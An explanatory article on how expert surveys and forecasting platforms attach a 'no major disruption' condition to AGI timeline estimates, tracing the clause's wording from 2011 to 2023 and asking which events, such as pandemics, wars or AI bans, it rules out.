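# "No major disruption" assumptions in AGI surveys and forecasting questions

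## What does it mean to forecast AGI assuming no major disruption?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Research groups, forecasting websites and betting exchanges publish estimates of when it will arrive, but many of those estimates apply only if no war, ban or other major disruption interferes first.

The best-known case is an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a combined forecast of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It defines HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines need only be feasible, not adopted. The abstract gives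 both dates only "if science continues undisrupted", because AI Impacts had told respondents to assume this.

2047 is therefore the year by which HLMI has even odds of being possible if no major disruption to science occurs. This forecast does not account for the chance of such a disruption, so it is narrower than the one most readers would have in mind.

### A timeline is a curve

People usually quote an "AGI timeline" as a date, which summarizes a curve showing the probability that AGI will have arrived by each future year. This probability can't fall over time. The median is the year when it reaches 50%, so AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never.

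If a question allows the answer "or never," a forecaster who sees a 30% chance that AGI never arrives should draw a cumulative probability curve that levels off at 70%. A forecaster who thinks AGI will probably never arrive has no median arrival date to report.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the AI Impacts data and marked the 20% point (2031) and the 80% point (2110) on the published HLMI curve, which has a median of 2047. The curve therefore gives a one-in-five chance of HLMI within eight years of the survey and a one-in-five chance of still not having it after 87 years. Adamczewski recommends against reducing the results to the median year, and recommends that a short summary give two points on the curve instead.

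### Where the curves come from

AI Impacts collected only three points on a probability curve from each survey respondent, using one of two question formats. Half the respondents saw probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. For HLMI, their median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years, according to Adamczewski's tabulation. The other half saw spans of 10, 20 and 40 years and estimated the probability of HLMI within each, and their median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%. The median answers therefore put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away in the first format and 40 years away in the second, even though AI Impacts assigned respondents to the formats at random.

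Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points and averaged the 1,714 curves year by year. The year 2047 comes from that average, and quite possibly no respondent wrote it down.

On a forecasting platform, participants draw the distribution themselves. Metaculus, a website where anyone can register predictions, has each forecaster drag one or more bell curves along a scale of dates. After the event, forecasters are scored on how high their distribution was at the true date, which gives them a reason to be honest that survey respondents lack. About 1,900 people have forecast on the site's long-running question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and their combined estimate in early December 2026 was 15 April 2030. The median had been 2033 in February, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*,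 a review of AGI forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The question uses its own four-part test for "general AI", and one part requires robotic skill, so the date is not directly comparable with the survey's.

The upper bound of such a question is the last date on its scale. On an older copy of the Metaculus page, the upper bound was December 2199, and forecasters had placed 1.7% of their probability beyond it. That 1.7% has to cover both AGI arriving after 2199 and AGI never arriving.

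Prediction markets estimate the curve one point at a time, through contracts with different dates. Each contract pays a fixed sum, say a dollar, if something happens before its date. If it trades at 64 cents, the traders collectively treat the event as roughly 64% likely. Kalshi, a US exchange, has offered such contracts since at least the start of 2024, when it certified one on whether OpenAI would claim to have achieved AGI by a given date, according to the federal regulator's listing, the CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024). In June 2026, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a wallet app's display of Kalshi contracts on any company announcing AGI, showed a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. The remaining 27% covers a later announcement or none. These are odds on an announcement, which a company could make too early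 or decline to make.

### Derailments and accelerants

Some of the uncertainty in these curves is about the research itself: whether current methods will keep working, how fast chips will improve, and how hard the remaining problems are. The rest is about the world around the research.

A derailment is an event outside the ordinary course of research that stops AGI or delays it for a long time. The standard example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Metaculus includes such an attack among the factors it displays beside its general AI question. A training method that turns out not to work doesn't count as a derailment, because setbacks like this are part of the ordinary uncertainty of research.

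An accelerant is an event or process that brings AGI forward. The current example is AI doing AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that research at the AI company Anthropic is moving at roughly double its past pace. METR guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone speeds up research 1.7-fold. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. This milestone is narrower than AGI. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers without any humans than have the best human team without any AI.

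They add their own condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their date therefore allows for something that speeds up progress but excludes a deliberate pause. The older survey wording may or may not be one-sided in the same way, but their forecast shows that "no disruption" need not mean "nothing unusual happens".

### Three forecasts that sound alike

Suppose a commuter asks how likely a train is to arrive by nine o'clock, on a line where the drivers sometimes strike. The question could mean three different things.

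Suppose that on 50 of 100 mornings the line is fully staffed, nobody strikes, and the train is on time 45 times. On the other 50, the line is short of drivers. The drivers are fed up and strike on 20 of those mornings, so no train comes. On the remaining 30, the train runs but is on time only 15 times.

- The *unconditional* forecast counts everything, strikes included. The train is on time on 60 mornings out of 100, so the chance is 60%.
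- The *conditional* forecast looks only at mornings without a strike. There are 80 of those and the train is on time on 60, so the chance is 75%.
- The *disruption-removed* forecast supposes that somebody prevents the strikes and changes nothing else. Trains now run on the 20 former strike mornings, but the line is still short of drivers, so only ten of them are on time. That makes 70 out of 100, or 70%.

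"The train will probably be on time if there is no strike" could mean either the 75% or the 70%. The two figures differ because the line was already better staffed on the mornings without a strike, so those mornings are not a representative sample of all mornings.

Similarly, if AGI is hard and takes sixty years, there is more time for a war to come first than if it is easy and takes five. AGI is therefore more likely to have been easy in the futures where it arrives with no war before it, and a forecast based only on those futures will be earlier than one that imagines somebody had prevented the wars. The AI Impacts instruction does not specify which of these forecasts a respondent should give. Most respondents probably didn't think about the difference and simply pictured research carrying on as usual.

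A forecast can also be conditional only on AGI arriving by some date, with no mention of disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters answered in two steps in April and May 2026. They gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year this would happen if it did. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% probability that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

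The even odds of AGI by 2050 apply only to the 80% of futures in which the panel comes to agree, so the overall chance is nearer 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% somewhere between those years. These figures are rough, since they come from multiplying the medians of two separate answers. The other 20% can't be used as an estimate of derailment risk, because it includes not only wars and bans but also futures in which AGI is very hard or the panel never agrees on what it is looking at.

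### Where the condition gets in

The wording of a question can make a forecast conditional, as it did in the AI Impacts survey. In a survey, the wording is the only way to set a condition, because nobody scores the answers later.

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets later check forecasts against what happened, so they need resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding how a question turned out and therefore who scores well or gets paid. Metaculus wants its questions to be objectively resolvable, and in its guidelines it asks question writers to consider how the criteria would apply "when something you don't expect happens anyway". For an AGI question, the unexpected event might be a nuclear war.

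The rules displayed with the Kalshi contracts say that an announcement of "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" systems does not count, but they contain no exception for catastrophes. If a war in 2028 shuts down the AI industry and no company has announced AGI by the deadline, the people who bet against an announcement win. A trader who fears such a war should therefore pay less for the contract, which makes the price an unconditional forecast. If the exchange had promised to cancel all bets in the event of a major war, the trader would have no reason to pay less because of that risk. The price would then be a forecast conditional on no major war, though the contract's title could stay the same. Some questions on forecasting platforms do have rules like this, and readers can't tell which ones from the headline date alone.

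### Why it matters to someone planning by the date

People who repeat the survey's result tend to leave out the condition. 80,000 Hours, which writes for people choosing careers, gives the result as "50% by 2047" without mentioning disruption. Even Adamczewski, who writes about how to present the survey properly, leaves the condition out of his suggested summaries and includes it only in a footnote. His summary merges the HLMI answers with answers to a sister question about the automation of all occupations, which came without the instruction, so no single condition would have fitted both. But the sister question, whose 50% date was 2116, is seldom quoted. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the survey and found seven that reported either date, six of which gave only the HLMI date, the one with the condition attached.

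How much harm this does depends on the plan. A pension fund that wants to know whether people will still be earning wages in 2047 needs the unconditional forecast, because it must also plan for futures in which a war stops AI. A safety researcher asking how much time is left to prepare may be better served by a conditional date, since the preparation is of little use if AGI never comes. A ban on advanced AI would itself be a derailment, so a legislator weighing one needs to compare forecasts with and without the ban, all else equal.

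Another problem with using 2047 is its age. Respondents to these surveys have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022, as 80,000 Hours notes, they thought AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. More recent forecasters have also underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions) had expected even slower progress. Leaving out the no-disruption condition therefore makes 2047 too early as a plain forecast, while its age probably makes it too late. Correcting only for the condition could make the forecast less accurate than correcting for neither.

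## Which expert surveys make the assumption, and in what words?

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a first version of the condition for a conference poll in January 2011. Bostrom and Vincent Müller reworded it for a larger poll in 2012, and AI Impacts used their sentence word for word in its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the last of which produced the 2047 date. Over the same period, the definition of the AI in question became much harder to meet.

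At least one earlier poll did not make this assumption. In 2006 the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% of the 123 people who voted chose "never". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the question, which has no condition attached. People who chose "never" could have thought that such a machine was impossible, or that civilisation wouldn't last long enough to build one.

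### From "global catastrophe" to "major negative disruption"

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) reports the results of a paper questionnaire that Sandberg and Bostrom handed out at the Future of Humanity Institute's Winter Intelligence conference. Both worked at the institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival, among other things. They got 35 copies back, a response rate of about 41%. Eight of the respondents worked in AI or robotics, eight in computer science or engineering, and six in philosophy.

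The poll asked when a machine would be able to substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that require scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The question began "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress" and asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine being developed. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Answers for the 50% chance ranged from 2030 to 3050, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results with "a large grain of salt".

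Respondents could also write "never". Since they were assuming no catastrophe, this meant roughly that nobody can build the machine or that nobody will choose to. Two of the 35 answers implied that the machine was impossible, and three more implied a chance of between 50% and 90% that it would ever arrive.

Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger and more varied sample. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they polled four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 answered. The response rate was highest among the AGI conference attendees, at 65%, and lowest among the Greek association's members, at 10%.

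They also changed the definition. Because the phrase "human-level intelligence" put some people off, they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They also rewrote the condition, asking respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This rules out more than the 2011 wording did, since a disruption can be major without being global, and can disrupt science without halting it.

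The median respondent gave 2022 as the year for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The four groups' median years for a 50% chance were between 2040 and 2050.

Respondents could also tick a box marked "never" for each of the three probabilities. Two people ticked it for the 10% point, seven for the 50% point and 28, or 16.5%, for the 90% point. A respondent could correctly tick "never" for the 90% point without believing that HLMI was impossible. Someone who saw a 20% chance that it was impossible, for example, could never be 90% confident that it would arrive.

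Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This hardly affects the median for the 50% point, where only seven of 170 people answered "never". It matters more for the 90% point, where 28 did, and 2075 is the median of the roughly 142 answers that named a year. If the 28 count as later than any year, the median of the whole group moves to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, which would be 2075 at the earliest and probably some years later. The 2075 date therefore excludes both disrupted futures, which the instruction ruled out, and the people who most doubted that HLMI would ever come.

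### Where the clause stands in the AI Impacts questionnaires

In 2016 AI Impacts, working with researchers at Oxford and Yale, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Its results page, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), describes the main question as "much like Müller and Bostrom's", with a refined definition.

AI Impacts made Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI considerably stricter but kept their no-disruption assumption word for word. Müller and Bostrom had asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, while AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, Müller and Bostrom's sentence appears above both versions of the HLMI question, the one answered in years and the one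 answered in probabilities.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported a combined forecast that reached a 50% probability after 45 years, in 2061. The simple median among people who named a year was 2057, and this is the figure most comparable to the older polls. AI Impacts noted that earlier surveys gave dates between 2035 and 2050, and found the later date less surprising because the definition had changed.

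AI Impacts reran the survey in the summer of 2022, contacting about 4,271 researchers and receiving 738 responses, some of them partial. On the results page for the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the combined forecast reaches 50% in 2059. Grace and colleagues ran the survey again in 2023, widening the pool from two publication venues to six, and got 2047. They also corrected the 2022 date to 2060 after small changes to their code. The date therefore moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, with the same definition and condition in all three surveys.

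The instruction to assume no major disruption appears on only one of the 42 printed pages of the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and each respondent saw a random selection of those pages. It is in the first block of questions, labelled "HLMI basic", after the definition of HLMI and reminders to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The instruction is printed twice because the question has two versions, so a respondent who got one version read it once. It begins "For the purposes of this question", so it applies only to the question it introduces.

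The next block of questions, about jobs, omits the instruction about disruption, though it repeats the reminders about juries and feasibility in almost the same words. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. It then asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and to say when they expected full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

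The assumption also doesn't appear in the long list of individual tasks, which ranges from folding laundry to writing a best-seller. AI Impacts instead told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not the lab would choose to.

Most people who dated FAOL probably never saw the instruction in the HLMI question and so could not have applied it to the job questions. The two blocks seem to have been alternatives. Both are labeled "1 of 7" in the questionnaire, and Grace and colleagues write in their 2017 paper that most participants got the HLMI question while a subset got the one about labor. The missing instruction is one of several possible reasons why the FAOL dates are so much later.

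The difference is easy to miss in the published results because Grace and colleagues put 45 forecasts from the 2023 survey on a single chart, covering 39 tasks, four occupations, HLMI and FAOL. Only the HLMI forecast came with the condition. Taken literally, this means the forecast for laundry-folding robots includes the risk of a war while the HLMI forecast doesn't, though few respondents were probably thinking about war when they answered the laundry question.

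### Two surveys that may have left it out

Two other teams polled researchers about similar milestones between the first two AI Impacts surveys, and neither seems to have told its main sample to assume no major disruption.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in summer 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They avoided terms such as AGI and asked when AI systems would be able to do a given share of all the tasks people are currently paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI systems would be able to do 99% of those tasks within 50 years, or by about 2068. *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes the survey questions in some detail and mentions no assumption about disruption.

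They borrowed Müller and Bostrom's treatment of "never". They counted any answer of more than 5,000 years as a "never" and set it aside, and 15 people gave at least one such answer. Some of them commented that they thought the milestone was impossible. But without a no-disruption clause, a "never" could also have come from someone who expected a catastrophe first.

The other survey is harder to classify because it had two samples. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that polled a new group of researchers and re-polled people who had answered in 2016. The returning group, 49 of whom could be matched to their earlier answers, got the old definition of HLMI and the old instruction to assume no major negative disruption. Their combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change was too uncertain to be statistically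 significant.

The new group was given a different definition: machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. As a group, the 289 people who answered gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2060. Zhang and colleagues mention the instruction about disruption only for the returning group, as part of keeping the earlier survey's wording.

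They nonetheless compare the fresh group's forecast of 2060 with a recalculated 2058 from the 2016 survey and conclude that opinion had been stable. If the fresh group did answer without the instruction, its forecast allows for disruption, while the 2016 forecast excludes it. That would make the fresh group's date later, but the new definition is also easier to meet, which would make it earlier. These effects could offset each other, so the similar dates are weak evidence that opinion had been stable. AI Impacts warned in 2022 that much of the 2019 data was not directly comparable with its own, but it cited the rewording in general, not this instruction.

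The table compares the wordings. The dates record what researchers thought at the time, and the tests differ too much to read the last column as a trend.

| Survey | Respondents | AI has arrived when machines can… | Stated condition | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 people at one conference | substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress" | 2050 |
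| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 170 people from four groups | do most professions as well as a typical person | "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" | 2040 |
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | 352 machine-learning researchers | do every task better and more cheaply than workers | As in 2012–13 | 2061 |
| 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 164 people at three conferences | do 99% of the tasks people are paid for | None mentioned | about 2068 |
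| 2019, Zhang and colleagues, fresh group | 289 machine-learning researchers | do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid person | None mentioned | 2060 |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues, returning group | 49 respondents from 2016 | do every task better and more cheaply than workers | As in 2012–13 | 2076 |
| 2022, AI Impacts | 738 machine-learning researchers | do every task better and more cheaply than workers | As in 2012–13 | 2059 |
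| 2023, Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers, 1,714 of them on HLMI | do every task better and more cheaply than workers | As in 2012–13 | 2047 |

The condition is not a fixture of every survey since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, for one, had no such instruction.

### Why the condition is there

None of these researchers explains why the condition is there. Sandberg and Bostrom present the question and then the answers, without discussing the wording. Müller and Bostrom quote the 2011 question and call it "quite similar" to their own, but don't comment on the change from "global catastrophe" to "major negative disruption". They write that they chose questions that would allow comparison with earlier polls, and they thank Sandberg for help with the wording. Zhang and colleagues kept the old phrasing for the returning group for consistency. The closest thing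 to a stated reason is therefore consistency with earlier surveys, which doesn't explain why the condition was first included.

There is still a sensible case for the clause. AI researchers know about AI, but their training doesn't help them estimate the risk of a nuclear war. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack "expertise in non-technical factors that influence the trajectory of AI". An instruction to set such factors aside would keep the question within the respondents' expertise, and anyone who wanted a full forecast could combine their answers with someone else's estimate of the probability of war. The clause also makes "never" easier to interpret, as it did in 2011. Two people from an institute that studied human extinction were also more likely than most pollsters to think of catastrophe.

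AI Impacts put the instruction only above the question it modelled on Müller and Bostrom's, not above the questions about jobs and tasks. It probably copied the instruction along with the question, and nobody decided afresh whether it belonged in the survey. If the reason had been that machine-learning researchers aren't competent to forecast wars, AI Impacts should have put the instruction above the job questions too, since researchers are no better at forecasting wars when they are asked about jobs.

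### How the condition gets lost

Respondents to the HLMI question read the condition immediately before answering, but readers of the results often never saw it. The omission began in the researchers' own summaries.

The summary of the blog post that announced the 2011 poll, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011), gives 2050 as the median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence and doesn't mention catastrophe. AI Impacts' later page on the poll, *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, also opens with 2050 and leaves out the condition about catastrophe, but it quotes the full question a few lines down.

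Müller and Bostrom likewise state the assumption about disruption where they reprint the question, but not in their abstract or conclusions. The abstract gives a one in two chance of HLMI "around 2040-2050", rising to nine in ten by 2075. It also gives the 2075 date without mentioning the 28 people who ticked "never".

The 2016 survey is the worst case because Grace and colleagues didn't mention the no-disruption condition in their 2017 paper. An appendix covers the definition of HLMI, the two versions of the question and the method of fitting curves to the answers, but it omits the one instruction that changes what the 2061 date means. The paper was widely cited, but readers would have had to look up the questionnaire to find the condition, and few people do that.

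Later academic work repeated the forecasts without the assumption of no major disruption. Gruetzemacher and colleagues review the earlier surveys and omit the assumption when they give Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and the 2016 survey's 45 years. Zhang and colleagues also omit it when they cite the 2016 result, even though two of them, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had worked on that survey and the team was giving the same instruction to returning respondents.

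AI Impacts restored the condition in 2022. The summary on its results page attaches it to the 2059 date. In the announcement, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), Katja Grace gives the dates from both surveys and adds that "all of these estimates are conditional". That includes the 2061 date, a result that the paper five years earlier had reported without the condition. The abstract of the 2023 paper keeps the condition but drops the words "major" and "negative". Taken literally, this wording rules out more than the respondents did, but readers can still see that the estimate is conditional.

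Journalists who cited the 2022 survey seem to have been interested mostly in danger rather than dates. AI Impacts lists ten notable places that cited it, five of them in the *New York Times* and others in *The Economist*, *Bloomberg*, *Vox* and *Politico*. Several of the titles, such as "How generative models could go wrong" in *The Economist*, are about danger. One of the survey's best-known figures on danger is also conditional. The median respondent, instructed to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, gave a 5% chance that its long-run effect would be "extremely bad". Anyone who repeats this as the chance that AI turns out extremely badly drops that assumption, much as people do when they quote the survey's dates without the assumption of no major disruption.

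Stating the condition in the abstract doesn't guarantee that others will repeat it. The 80,000 Hours review left it out when reporting the 2023 result, even though it begins the sentence of the abstract that gives the date.

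## Which events does "major negative disruption" rule out?

The condition is that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". AI Impacts didn't define a disruption or give respondents an example of one, so even a reader who sees the condition has to guess what it excludes.

The collapse of industrial civilisation, or a nuclear war that destroyed most of the world's research centres, would be a major negative disruption on any reading, so respondents should have assumed that neither would happen. A few years of scarce research grants are normal in science, so respondents should have allowed for them. The events people argue about, such as a ban on advanced AI or a war over Taiwan, are much harder to classify, because almost every word in the clause has at least two reasonable readings.

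### Word by word

"Human scientific activity" could mean all of science, or only AI research and the chip industry that supplies it. Suppose a government bans advanced AI. Biologists, physicists and most computer scientists would keep working, so a literal reader would conclude that a ban doesn't disrupt human scientific activity and would include the risk of one in the forecast. A reader who goes by the sentence's apparent purpose would exclude that risk, because a ban would stop the research the forecast is about. It is also unclear whether "scientific" covers the work of companies, which build the largest AI models. A market crash could bankrupt several of them while university science continued.

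"Continues" could mean that research doesn't stop, or that it stays on its present path. AI progress has depended on fast-growing spending and computing power, so research could easily continue without stopping but fall far behind the trend. What counts as the present path also depends on when someone answers. The US government introduced broad limits on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Those limits were part of the present path by the 2023 survey, but would have been a departure from it for anyone who answered in 2016.

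"Major" could describe the size of the event or the size of its effect on AI. A pandemic that kills millions is a major event even if AI research hardly slows, while a blockade of Taiwan with few casualties could set AI back for years. The 2022 AI Impacts survey gives a rough scale for the effect on AI. Respondents estimated how much less progress there would have been in recent years under various shortages. The median answer was 25% less with half the researcher effort, 35% less with half the funding, and 60% less if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of five instead of 20. By these estimates, a shock to the chip supply could do more damage than losing half the researchers. The estimates are shaky, though. When Grace and colleagues repeated the questions in 2023, they got more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the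 questions.

"Negative" could mean bad for research or bad for people. Most readers probably don't notice the difference, because a war is both. A careful international slowdown might be bad for research and good for people, and many AI researchers would welcome one. Grace and colleagues asked 675 respondents in 2023 what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Someone in the first group could reasonably say that a slowdown is a disruption but not a negative one, and keep it in the forecast. (The word also seems to leave helpful disruptions in.)

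The table applies these readings to the main candidates.

| Event | A respondent keeps it in the forecast if… | A respondent leaves it out if… |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or collapse of civilisation | no reasonable reading allows this | on any reading |
| Ordinary funding cycle | on any reading | no reasonable reading allows this |
| Pandemic | "major" refers to the effect on AI, and the effect is small | "major" refers to the size of the event |
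| War over Taiwan | "scientific activity" means laboratories, and most stay open | it includes the supply of chips |
| Crash in AI investment | "continues" means research doesn't stop | "continues" means research keeps its pace |
| New export controls | research goes on with fewer chips, or in other countries | "continues" means research keeps its pace |
| Legal ban on advanced AI | "scientific activity" means all of science | it means AI research |
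| Voluntary slowdown by AI companies | "negative" means harmful, and the slowdown is prudent | "negative" means less research |

Some of the disputed cases are clearer than others. Most respondents who thought of a war over Taiwan probably excluded it from their forecasts, because it is close to what most people would picture on reading "major negative disruption". They are more likely to have allowed for an investment crash, since AI has lost its funding before and researchers know those episodes as part of the field's history. Bans and slowdowns are the hardest to classify, partly because of the reminder to consider feasibility, not adoption. A respondent could take it to mean that laws don't matter at all, because a law can forbid building something that is still feasible. But a ban that stops the research would also delay feasibility, because it would keep people from learning how to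 build HLMI.

### Would COVID-19 have counted?

The clause has had one real test, the COVID-19 pandemic. It closed laboratories and universities around the world less than four years after respondents answered the first AI Impacts survey in May and June 2016. If the pandemic was a major negative disruption, the survey's assumption failed and its 2061 forecast no longer applies.

The best early evidence on how the pandemic affected scientists' work comes from *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists*, by Myers, Tham and colleagues. In April 2020 they surveyed 4,535 lead researchers in the United States and Europe, mostly at universities. Average working time had fallen from 61 hours a week to 54, and time spent on research had fallen by 24%. Research time had fallen by 30–40% in laboratory sciences such as biochemistry and chemistry, and least in mathematics, statistics, computer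 science and economics. The largest falls were up to four times the smallest, which suggests a drop of roughly 10% in the least affected fields. However, 21% of the scientists reported spending more time on research than before.

Only 1.6% of the people Myers and colleagues contacted replied, and those whose work had changed most, for better or worse, may have been more willing to reply. An open online questionnaire by the OECD (2020) suggests milder disruption. In 15% of responses, scientists reported less intense work, and in about 20% they reported more. The OECD warned that the sample didn't represent any definite population.

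Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*, ran a similar survey in January 2021 and found that total working time had recovered to within 2.2 hours a week of its pre-pandemic level. But scientists had started fewer new projects. The share who started none rose from about 9% in 2019 to 27% in 2020. Among those who did no research on COVID-19, new projects fell by 36%, or about one fewer per person than the usual three a year. The fall was much the same across fields, this time including computer science.

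The answers from the 2022 survey allow a crude estimate of whether that disruption was "major". If halving researcher effort reduces progress by 25%, and the effect is proportional, a year with 24% less research time loses about 12% of its progress, or six weeks. For a field that lost 10% of its research time, the delay is two or three weeks. Even this assumes that the low of April 2020 lasted all year, which it didn't. The lost projects could add to the delay later, and neither survey covers the company laboratories that build the largest models. Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong for the delay to matter in a 45-year forecast.

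Judged as a world event, however, COVID-19 was about as major as anything since 1945, and a 2016 respondent asked to imagine it might well have thought the assumption ruled it out. AI Impacts doesn't seem to have thought the assumption had failed. Its 2022 results page compares the new date directly with the 2016 one and never mentions the pandemic. That is probably the right judgment, but it was made with the outcome known. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 could also use the pandemic as a benchmark. Some may have taken "major disruption" to mean something like COVID-19, and others something much worse.

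### Slowdowns and bans in 2026

When AI Impacts first used the clause, hardly anyone was proposing to slow AI down. By the 2023 survey the idea was familiar, because the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. In 2026 it became an active political issue, and three proposals from that year show how well the clause would work in a survey of researchers now.

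The mildest case is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter asks only for the tools, and building them disrupts nothing, so a respondent should include it in the forecast. A literal reader might also include any later use of the tools by governments, since slowing automated AI development needn't stop any human scientist from working.

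Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law requiring risk assessments and outside tests, with government power to block risky training runs and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Most of this resembles the rules for drug companies, and few people would call clinical trials a major negative disruption of medicine. Ten 60-to-90-day waits would add roughly two years, or less if other work continued during them, which is a small delay for someone who expects HLMI in 2047. But even two or three would take up much of the remaining time for someone who expects it in 2028. So whether the plan counts as "major" depends partly on the respondent's forecast. The power to block training is harder to classify, because its effect depends on how often a government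 uses it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the hardest case to classify. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to *Reason* magazine's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. HLMI would very likely fall under such a ban, but American science outside advanced AI would continue, as would AI research in other countries. On the literal reading, the clause therefore doesn't exclude the Act, and respondents should allow for the chance that it passes. On the purposive reading, they should ignore that chance, because the clause is meant to exclude events of this kind.

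The literal reading fits the wording better, since anyone who wanted to exclude a ban could have written "AI research" instead of "human scientific activity". But respondents spend a few seconds on the sentence, and many probably take it as a general instruction to imagine AI research continuing as usual. Lifland and colleagues' condition avoids this problem by ruling out a "substantial deliberate slowdown". "Substantial" is as vague as "major", but the condition clearly excludes a ban. All three proposals are also reactions to AI progress, which makes it harder to treat them as outside shocks.

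### Nobody has checked how respondents read it

No published study seems to examine how respondents understood the clause. The most obvious evidence would be answers to a question that AI Impacts put directly below it, "Do you have any comments on your interpretation of this question?" The 2022 questionnaire included this optional question under both versions of the HLMI question. In 2016, judging from AI Impacts' printout, it appeared only for people assigned a random number between 21 and 30, apparently out of 100. Around 35 of the 352 respondents at most would therefore have seen it, and they could leave it blank.

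AI Impacts has published no analysis of these comments, though its 2016 results page does sort 74 other free-text answers, about popular misunderstandings of AI, into categories. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the full anonymised responses, so a researcher could start with whatever comments they contain. A handful of volunteered comments would be weak evidence, though, because people who misread a sentence don't usually realise it.

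The older poll offers even less evidence of how respondents read the assumption. Müller and Bostrom didn't ask them to explain their reading, and gave them only one optional comments field for the whole questionnaire. The website of PT-AI, a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI, publishes the responses on a page titled *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. The computer scientist Bart Selman, for instance, wrote about IBM's Watson, self-driving cars and how society should absorb such advances.

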